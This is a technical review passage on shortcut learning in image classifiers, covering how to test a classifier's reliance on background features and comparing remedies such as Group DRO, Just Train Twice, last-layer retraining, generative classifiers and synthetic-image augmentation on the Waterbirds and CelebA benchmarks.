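A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a feature from a representation, like the ones that predicted JPEG settings. The network may not use the feature that the probe predicts. Suppose a representation has two numbers, $h = (\text{bird}, \text{background})$, and the final layer computes the score $s = 1 \cdot \text{bird} + 0 \cdot \text{background}$. A probe can predict the background perfectly, but changing the background number doesn't change the score. Müller and Berens' retinal classifier became more robust even as its shortcut feature became easier to predict. A failed linear probe doesn't prove the information is absent, because later layers may extract it with a non-linear rule.

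A probe or an intervention at one layer may catch only part of a network's reliance on a shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and on clean data, and finds that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network. Early layers mostly add information about the shortcut, while later ones mostly lose information about the intended feature.

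Interventions can also damage more than the feature they target. When Achara, Manickam and colleagues covered random cells of tissue images, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about 6 points with a 16 by 16 grid, but by more than 20 with a 56 by 56 grid. The finer masks probably made the images less like those in the training set. Without random masks as a comparison, one could mistake the effect of the masking itself for reliance on the covered regions.

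### What shows that a classifier uses a feature

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) sets out a sequence of tests for text classifiers that also suits images. First, the feature has to correlate with a label, and the correlation has to hold in a separate part of the data. Next, the classifier has to give that label more often when the feature is present, even on examples where the label is wrong. Finally, the researchers edit each example to remove the feature, check that the feature is gone and the correct label hasn't changed, and measure how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the feature changes.

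On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the tests confirmed that BERT, a language model, used nine of ten candidate features and that a related model, RoBERTa, used six. On a sentiment task, no feature passed the final test, regardless of how strong its correlation in the data was. A correlation in the training data is therefore only a reason to test whether the model uses that feature.

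For Waterbirds, the equivalent edit is to paste the same bird $b_i$ onto water and onto land and average the difference over $n$ birds:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(\text{waterbird} \mid b_i, \text{water}) - p(\text{waterbird} \mid b_i, \text{land})\big]$$

The bird has to stay the same size and in the same place, and the auditor should choose the backgrounds without looking at the classifier's answers. Li's control, which pastes each object back onto its own photograph, would show how much of the change comes from the pasting. If $\Delta$ is clearly positive and the control has little effect, the classifier uses something about the background, at least for birds and scenes like these. Further edits that change one property at a time are needed to find out whether it relies on colour, texture or the horizon.

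The result is harder to interpret when removing a feature barely changes the classifier's answers. If a tag and the brightness of an X-ray both identify the hospital, removing only the tag may leave the answers unchanged because the classifier can still use the brightness. The auditor would have to remove both at once to find out whether the classifier relies on either.

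## Retraining when the shortcut is known

If tests show that a classifier relies on the background, researchers can label the background of each image and use those labels to retrain the classifier. In standard training on Waterbirds, a network can do badly on the 56 images of waterbirds on land with little effect on its average loss. Most remedies give such exceptions more influence on training. They differ in how many group labels they need and how much of the network they retrain.

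### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss over all images with the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues gave each group a weight $q_g$ that changes gradually. If $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ a step size, the update is

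$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_{k} q_k\, e^{\eta \ell_k}}$$

The network then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g \ell_g$. The table shows one update with invented losses, starting from equal weights of 0.25 and using a deliberately large step of $\eta = 0.5$. (The published algorithm updates the weights from small random samples instead of all four groups at once.)

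| Group | Share of training images | Loss | $e^{0.5\,\ell_g}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.730 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.220 | 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| Landbird on water | 0.038 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.012 | 2.0 | 2.72 | 0.41 |

With these losses, waterbirds on land would account for 12% of the total loss in standard training. The new weights raise that share to 72%, so the next step mainly improves the network on that group. If the group's loss later falls below those of the other groups, the weight shifts to them.

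This does little for a network that can fit every training image. If the network has memorised even the 56 waterbirds on land, all four group losses can be close to zero. The largest is then close to zero too, so the network satisfies both the new objective and the old one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, by stopping training early or using much stronger weight decay. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

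| Training | Standard, Waterbirds | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Standard, CelebA | Group DRO, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation alone made standard training worse. The network could no longer fit every training image, and standard training left the rare ones misclassified. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, it correctly classified only 35.7% of the images in its worst training group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

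Small groups are still easier to overfit. In the Group DRO network with strong weight decay, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group (56 images) as for the largest (3,498). It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

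Much of the benefit comes from balancing the groups. With tuned settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for standard training, 88.0% for a network that saw each group equally often, and 91.4% for Group DRO. On a text task, though, equal sampling did slightly worse than standard training, while Group DRO did 11 points better.

### Using a first model's mistakes

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used the mistakes of a first network as a substitute. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

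1. Train a network in the standard way, but only for $T$ steps.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a second network, counting each image in $E$ $\lambda$ times.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. This suits Waterbirds because a briefly trained network behaves much like the background rule, whose only mistakes are the 240 exceptions. Counting each of them 20 times would give them slightly more than half of the total weight.

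If the first network trains for too long, it fits every image and the error set is empty. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels, and found these labels essential. On average across two image tasks and two text tasks, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

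Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the exceptions after training, which avoids the need to choose $T$. By then the network classifies most images by a shared rule but has fitted the exceptions through details of individual images. Applying a fixed perturbation to the inputs therefore changes its answers far more often on the exceptions than on other images. Rebalancing the training set with the images found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, without group labels at any stage. Rebalancing with the true group labels gave 85.8%.

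*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) makes the inferred groups part of the network, called a neural classification tree. The network starts with one output per class. After a first round of training, each class splits into an easy branch, for the images the network classified correctly, and a hard branch for the rest. On Waterbirds, the network then has four outputs: easy landbird, hard landbird, easy waterbird and hard waterbird. The researchers first train only the new outputs to predict these four labels, then the whole network. A new image goes to the branch with the highest score, which also determines its class. Further rounds can split the branches again.

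Bayes' rule gives the share of exceptions to expect among the first network's errors. Suppose that the background matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the images, and that the network's answer follows the background with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Then

$$P(\text{exception} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, exceptions make up 72% of the errors but only 5% of the images. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their share of the errors drops to 32%. The method therefore depends on a first network that relies almost entirely on the shortcut.

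The hard landbird branch received 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch received 74.4% of waterbirds on land. The easy landbird branch kept 92.3% of landbirds on land. If the same rates held in the training set, the hard landbird branch would contain about 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 landbirds on land. It would have a much higher share of exceptions than the full dataset, but it would not contain only exceptions.

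The tree reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds. Garg and colleagues tuned it without group labels, using the lowest validation accuracy among the inferred groups. But the validation set contains many exceptions because its backgrounds are balanced, and this probably made the tuning easier.

### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods retrain most or all of the network. That may be unnecessary if the network has already learned to recognise birds but gives the background too much weight. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then evaluated each network on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

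| Matching backgrounds in training (%) | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Worst-group accuracy, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 | 38.4 | 94.0 |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well when there was no misleading background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for an image were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck contributes +2 to the waterbird score and a forest contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network classifies the image as a landbird, even though the duck's contribution favoured the correct class.

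Deep feature reweighting (DFR) reduces a network's reliance on a known shortcut by replacing only its final layer. It fits the new layer to the network's representations of held-out images, using equal numbers from each group. This amounts to training a linear classifier, so it takes very little computation. It also needs few group labels. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced set drawn from its four groups has at most 532.

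These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned some of their bird features before training on Waterbirds. To test whether this pretraining alone explained the result, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures that joined a simple digit to a harder digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. The harder half always determined the label. When the simple digit matched 95% or 99% of the labels, a network with a new last layer could classify the harder half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the simple digit matched every label, retraining the last layer still worked for digits and clothing, but much less well for vehicles.

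Shah and colleagues' networks may therefore still have represented the other half of such pictures, even though they relied entirely on the digit. But if the shortcut has no exceptions and is much simpler than the intended feature, the network may represent too little of the intended feature for a new last layer to use.

### Why a new last layer helps

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out images seemed to have the same imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that this was due to neural collapse, in which the training representations of each class gather at one point. The common groups would largely determine where that point lies. Held-out images would remain more spread out, so a new last layer trained on them might reach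 a max-margin solution that treated rare groups better.

Their experiments didn't support this. The measure of collapse didn't approach zero on any of four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. The new last layer was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. On Waterbirds, the correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was below 0.3.

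Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of rare to common images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, keeping the number of images fixed. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The result was often close to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance as the held-out set. The worst-group accuracies of the two approaches had an average correlation of more than 0.9 on Waterbirds and about 0.75 on CelebA, though each correlation was calculated from only five ratios.

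Some of the earlier gains on Waterbirds came from retraining on half of the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds.

A related method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), balances the groups indirectly. It retrains the last layer on images from the same source as the training set, and gives image $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an image with $p_i = 0.05$ counts about 37 times as much as one of the same class with $p_i = 0.95$. The exceptions gain the most weight because the first network does worst on them.

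Hill and colleagues don't explain why standard training learns the intended feature as well as the shortcut, or exactly how better-balanced images change the last layer's weight on each.

### Benchmark results

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called POTER. It compares each training image with validation images of the same label from the rare groups, gives the closest-matching training images more weight, and trains the network once with these weights. Most of the figures in the table below come from this paper. Those for DFR come from Luo and colleagues, and those for the tree from Garg and colleagues.

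| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds average (%) | Waterbirds worst group (%) | CelebA average (%) | CelebA worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.3 | 62.6 | 94.9 | 47.7 |
| Classification tree | None | 92.8 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.1 |
| JTT | Validation | 89.3 | 83.8 | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| AFR | Validation | 94.2 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 82.0 |
| POTER | Validation | 92.7 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
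| DFR | Validation | 93.3 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 92.7 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 89.3 |

Every remedy raises worst-group accuracy by at least 21 points on Waterbirds and 33 on CelebA, and lowers average accuracy by 2 to 8 points. Some loss is to be expected because the background helps predict the label of images from the original source. Retraining only the last layer does about as well as Group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels for every image.

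JTT and AFR use the validation labels only to choose their settings, while DFR and POTER also use them for training. Either way, an audit must already have identified the shortcut, and someone must label it in some of the images, even if the method needs no group labels for its training images.

### How far to trust the figures

Many tables in this field combine new measurements with figures copied from earlier papers, and the same method can have very different scores. Garg and colleagues list JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, not 83.8%. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list 69.1% for standard training and 78.6% for Group DRO, both from a shared benchmark. That is a gain of 9.5 points, compared with 28 in the table above.

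The gaps were even larger when Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, refitted several methods themselves:

| Method | Worst group on Waterbirds, refitted (%) | Worst group on Waterbirds, published (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.0 | 72.6 |
| Group DRO | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| AFR | 68.6 | 90.4 |
| DFR | 81.2 | 92.9 |

Octadion and colleagues warn that their refitted results are not directly comparable with the published ones. They trained only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training setup, whereas Group DRO normally trains the whole network. They also used different evaluation images. Standard training scored more than 20 points below its published figure, so much of the gap between the two sets of results is not specific to the remedies. On Waterbirds, AFR gained about 18 points over standard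 training in both sets, and DFR gained more in the refitted results than in the published ones. On CelebA, however, AFR gained less than 2 points in the refitted results, compared with 35 in the published ones. A remedy's published accuracy therefore poorly predicts its accuracy in a different setup.

Labelling errors in the dataset also affect the ranking. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report that Waterbirds labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, which cut its errors in that group by more than a third. The differences between Group DRO, AFR, POTER and DFR on Waterbirds are all smaller than this 3.5-point gain.

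Wrong labels are a particular problem for methods that give more weight to images with a high loss, because mislabelled images also have a high loss. When Jo and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped 10% of the training labels in Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9% for Group DRO and from 88.3% to 58.7% for AFR. It fell only from 90.9% to 89.4% for POTER, which doesn't use the loss to choose its weights, but POTER had validation images with correct labels to compare against.

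### When the exceptions change or are missing

Group labels help when the proportions of the groups change, but not necessarily when the images within a group change. Jo, Kim and Chae trained on a version of CelebA in which no blond men wore glasses, then tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the ordinary dataset. They then trained a network to withstand small shifts in its representations, allowing larger shifts for smaller groups, which raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1%.

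A training set with no exceptions is a more basic problem. The background rule then classifies every training image correctly, so Group DRO does not favour a rule about the bird over it, and JTT's first network has no exceptions to misclassify. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the exceptions from Waterbirds, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%.

Last-layer retraining can still work in this case if the held-out set contains exceptions, because the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on perfectly matched backgrounds had still learned to recognise birds. A few hundred photographs of ducks on land and songbirds over water might then be enough to repair the classifier. Someone would have to find or make those photographs first. (Other methods try to do without them.)

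## Reducing shortcuts that nobody has labelled

Researchers without group labels can still try to reduce shortcuts by changing what the network has to predict, training several models that must differ from one another, generating new images, or starting from a network that already recognises birds.

### Modelling the whole image

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the image given the label, and reaches its decision through Bayes' rule:

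$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}, \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The denominator is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model takes a label and an image with random noise added, and predicts the noise. To classify a new image, they added noise to it, ran the network once with each label and measured the errors. They repeated this with 100 samples of noise and chose the label with the lowest average error, which roughly corresponds to the highest $p(x \mid y)$.

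In ordinary training, a Waterbirds label takes 0.24 bits on average once the background is known, so learning about the bird can save at most that much per image. The generative loss counts the bits needed to describe the image itself. Knowing that the background is a forest does little to describe a beak, so modelling the bird can still reduce the loss on images where the background correctly predicts the label. This is an intuition and not a proof, because the network must also learn how the bird's appearance depends on the label.

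Li and colleagues tested the intuition on online comments. In an ordinary classifier, the gradients from comments that fitted the shortcut soon vanished, and the gradients from exceptions faded later. In the generative classifier, the gradients from both groups stayed about equally large. Also training an ordinary classifier to model the text didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from modelling the text given the label.

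A generative classifier can still use the background. Land appears behind 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds, so a land background favours "landbird" by a factor of 19. If bird and background are independent given the label, and the classes count equally, a waterbird on land gets the right label only when the bird's appearance is more than 19 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird. A perfect ordinary classifier would weigh the evidence the same way, but the two approaches differ in what real networks learn from limited data.

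The table compares them on five datasets. "Changed test" means the worst group for birds, hair colour and comments; a new hospital for tissue; and the worst region in a later period for satellite images. The middle column gives the best result from three other remedies, all used without group labels.

| Accuracy (%) | Same source, standard | Same source, generative | Changed test, standard | Changed test, best other remedy | Changed test, generative |
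|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA hair colour | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tissue samples | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Online comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The Waterbirds gain is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch, which explains the very low score for standard training. The 79.4% is also still below what group-based methods reach with pretrained networks. The generative classifier also used a pretrained component to compress the images. With a simple compression computed from the training images instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, although accuracy at the new hospital rose to 93.8%. On CelebA, it did only half a point better than balancing the two classes.

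Classifying an image into one of two classes takes 200 runs of a large network, an amount of computation that Li and colleagues call "impractically high". Generative classifiers can also be less accurate. In a linear version with artificial data, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while the ordinary method needed thousands. But when the researchers made the intended feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both kinds of test. The ordinary method also did better when the other inputs contained too little noise for it to memorise examples. The generative method favours features that agree consistently with the label, which helps only if the intended feature is one of them.

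### Training models that must differ

A second approach accepts that one model may learn the shortcut and trains others to use something else. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained a collection of small classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ together. Each minimised the usual loss $L$, and a penalty discouraged any two from responding to the same inputs:

$$\sum_i L(g_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \ne j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

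Here $h_k$ is the input to the classifiers for training image $k$, and $\nabla g_i(h_k)$ describes how the top class score of classifier $i$ changes with that input. Suppose the input has two numbers, one for a digit and one for a vehicle. Two classifiers that use only the digit both have the gradient (1, 0), and the product of their gradients is 1. If one of them uses only the vehicle instead, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the product drops to 0. Both can still fit every training image, but they will disagree on new images where the digit and vehicle conflict.

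The researchers tried this on pictures made of four blocks, each from a different dataset and each predicting the label perfectly. They then tested the models on pictures where only one block predicted the label, with a different block for each test. The table shows the accuracy of the best of 32 models on each test, where guessing gives 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 image |
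|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, different random starts | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Model trained on that block alone | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All 32 models trained from different random starts relied on the digit, while training with the penalty produced models that relied on each of the other blocks too. The gains were much smaller on ordinary photographs. When the task was to recognise activities such as climbing in places that didn't appear in training, the best of 64 models reached 67.1% accuracy with the penalty, compared with 64.9% without it.

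Those figures come from picking the model with the best accuracy on the test images. In practice, someone has to choose a model without those images, and in-distribution accuracy can't distinguish a model that uses the digit from one that uses the vehicle. Teney and colleagues suggest choosing with a small set of images from changed conditions, or having an expert inspect which parts of the picture each model uses. This takes less outside information than labelling groups throughout a training set, but the collection may not contain a model that relies on the intended feature. A model may mix that feature with a shortcut if there are too few models, and several may each learn part of it if there are too many.

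### Generating the missing images

Image generators can supply combinations that are rare in the training set, such as ducks in forests. SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, does this without group labels:

1. Compute CLIP's representation of every training image and cluster similar images within each class.
2. Invent a new word for each cluster and fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, on prompts that combine the class name with that word.
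3. Merge clusters whose words have come to mean nearly the same thing.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, choosing each cluster with a probability inversely proportional to its size.
5. Train a classifier on the real and generated images together, then retrain its last layer on generated images spread evenly over the clusters.

The fourth step can remove the correlation entirely. If the merged clusters matched the four Waterbirds groups exactly, the numbers would be:

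| Group | Real | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 56 | 3,554 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 3,491 | 3,547 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 1,063 | 1,247 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 185 | 1,242 |

The two kinds of bird would then be about equally common on either background. Real clusters are less tidy and may reflect pose or lighting. SAGE still reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% on CelebA and 89.5% on Waterbirds, where standard training reached 73.2%. But it can only enlarge clusters that exist, and there would be no cluster of waterbirds on land if the training set had no such images.

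Editing real photographs avoids this problem if someone knows what to edit. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out each bird and used a generator to create new surroundings. They trained the network to give the same bird similar representations in different surroundings, then applied Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, and 89.6% without the representation-matching step. Unlike SAGE, this method uses group labels.

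*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tried to find the necessary edits automatically. The method compares images that a classifier gets wrong with images it classifies confidently, and uses language models to propose what differs, such as the background. It then edits that property and checks whether the classifier's scores change. On Waterbirds, it correctly identified the background. Retraining with exact background swaps gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.5%, compared with only 80.0% for generated edits and 74.1% for standard training. Across the datasets where the true background was known, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the kind of background.

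Generated images can also contain shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on Stable Diffusion images that were all saved with the same JPEG setting. These networks were about as sensitive to JPEG settings and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The generator had apparently reproduced traces that were correlated with the classes in its own training data.

### Starting from a pretrained network

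In the description-length account, pretraining can shorten the description of the bird rule because the network already contains part of it, such as detectors for beaks and webbed feet. But if the network also detects water and trees, the description of the background rule becomes shorter too. Pretraining therefore helps only if it shortens the bird rule more than the background rule.

Li and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Waterbirds with standard training and got a worst-group accuracy of 32.2%. Luo and colleagues started from pretrained weights and got 73.2%, though the two studies also differed in other settings. Alavi's results suggest that pretraining affects which features are available. With a pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer on edited images raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%. With a network trained from scratch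 on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts, retraining the last layer reached only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network reached 71.3%. The network trained from scratch had apparently not learned enough about the animals for a new last layer to use. The datasets differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

Pretrained networks have shortcuts of their own. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photographs of animals in common and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on ice and on grass. CLIP models were notably less accurate in the unusual surroundings, while the change had limited effect on models trained on ImageNet labels. Wang and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that CLIP's training objective leads the model to match an object's captions with part of the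 background if the two are correlated strongly enough. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

Papers disagree about how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for two large CLIP models, isolating the animal from its surroundings left the gaps almost unchanged, at about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop to differences in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar classes. In a different test, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but worse with text inside images and with ambiguous class names such as "crane".

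Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, modified CLIP to ignore backgrounds. They first found that its representation of a composite picture is close to the sum of its representations of the object and the background. The cosine between the two was about 0.82, and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. If the same bird appears on $K$ random backgrounds, the average representation is therefore roughly

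$$a \approx v_{\text{bird}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background }k}$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the same value for every bird, so it no longer helps distinguish them. Zaazou and Thomas computed such an average for each cut-out bird and trained the network to output that average when given the bird on any background. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on Waterbirds.

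| Worst-group accuracy with CLIP (%) | 95% matching backgrounds | 100% matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| Trained on the same composites with class labels | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| Trained to ignore the background | 92.1 | 91.8 |

The last row shows that a classifier can exceed 90% when its Waterbirds training set contains no exceptions. But the network had already trained on composite images of birds on random backgrounds, made from the same two photo collections as Waterbirds. The middle row shows that these composites account for much of the gain. With one other set of CLIP weights, the composites alone gave 87.4%.

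The method also worked beyond those collections. It raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points on natural photographs of similar-looking birds. After training on cut-out vehicles that included no trucks, it raised worst-group accuracy at telling cars from trucks by 30 points. On Waterbirds, as few as 50 cut-out birds gave nearly the full benefit.

The method also worsened CLIP's scene recognition. Accuracy fell from 93% to 0% on classrooms and from 92% to 1% on canyons. The method can't help when the shortcut is part of the object, as with gender and hair colour in CelebA.

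### When there are several shortcuts

Ignoring the background may not be enough if the images contain other shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that reducing reliance on one shortcut can amplify reliance on another, which they called a Whac-a-Mole dilemma. One of their datasets shows cars with two shortcuts, the background and a second object nearby.

Alavi explains part of the effect by adding up the evidence for the correct class. Suppose the bird contributes 3 points, the background 4 and a watermark 2, and a shortcut's points are subtracted if it suggests the wrong class.

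| Image | Before | After removing the watermark's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background is misleading | 3 − 4 + 2 = +1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Both shortcuts are misleading | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

The classifier got the first image right only because the watermark helped outweigh the background. Removing the watermark's influence makes the classifier get that image wrong, even though the weight on the background hasn't changed. The worst case still improves. Real networks may also put more weight on the remaining shortcut, because losing one leaves more training error for the other to reduce.

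Alavi added watermarks to Waterbirds to test this. Training with random watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomising both the watermarks and the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Stojnić and colleagues say their results contradict the Whac-a-Mole result, because training a network to ignore JPEG settings also reduced the effect of the camera. If networks rely on fine pixel traces in general, suppressing fine pixel noise would weaken all of these cues at once. A background and a watermark have little in common, so suppressing one need not weaken the other.

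The tests also differ, so both findings could hold for the same network. The Whac-a-Mole effect appears on images where one shortcut had been correcting another, and Stojnić and colleagues didn't examine such images separately. One could check this by linking JPEG settings and camera type to the labels independently, then testing images where only one is misleading.

### When two features always agree

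If bird and background match in every training image, the labels can't show which one the classifier was meant to use, and more images from the same source don't help. Alavi cites a general result by Lin and colleagues (2022) that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

A preference for one feature must then come from outside the data. This is also true of generative classifiers. If the training data contains no waterbirds on land, a perfect model of that data gives an image of a duck on land a probability of zero under "waterbird", however clearly the duck is shown. Training several models may produce one that relies on the bird and another that relies on the background, but a person still has to choose between them. Zaazou and Thomas succeeded because they had decided beforehand that the bird mattered and the background didn't.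 For someone sorting photographs by habitat, the same training would have removed the feature they needed.

A small amount of outside information can be enough, but it has to be correct. Alavi proved that, in a linear model trained on noise-free data, a single edit that changes the bird but keeps the old label can make the model ignore the bird completely if another shortcut remains. One real image in which that shortcut is misleading makes the model use the bird again. On the watermarked Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 93.4% when the edits randomised only the backgrounds, and 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class.
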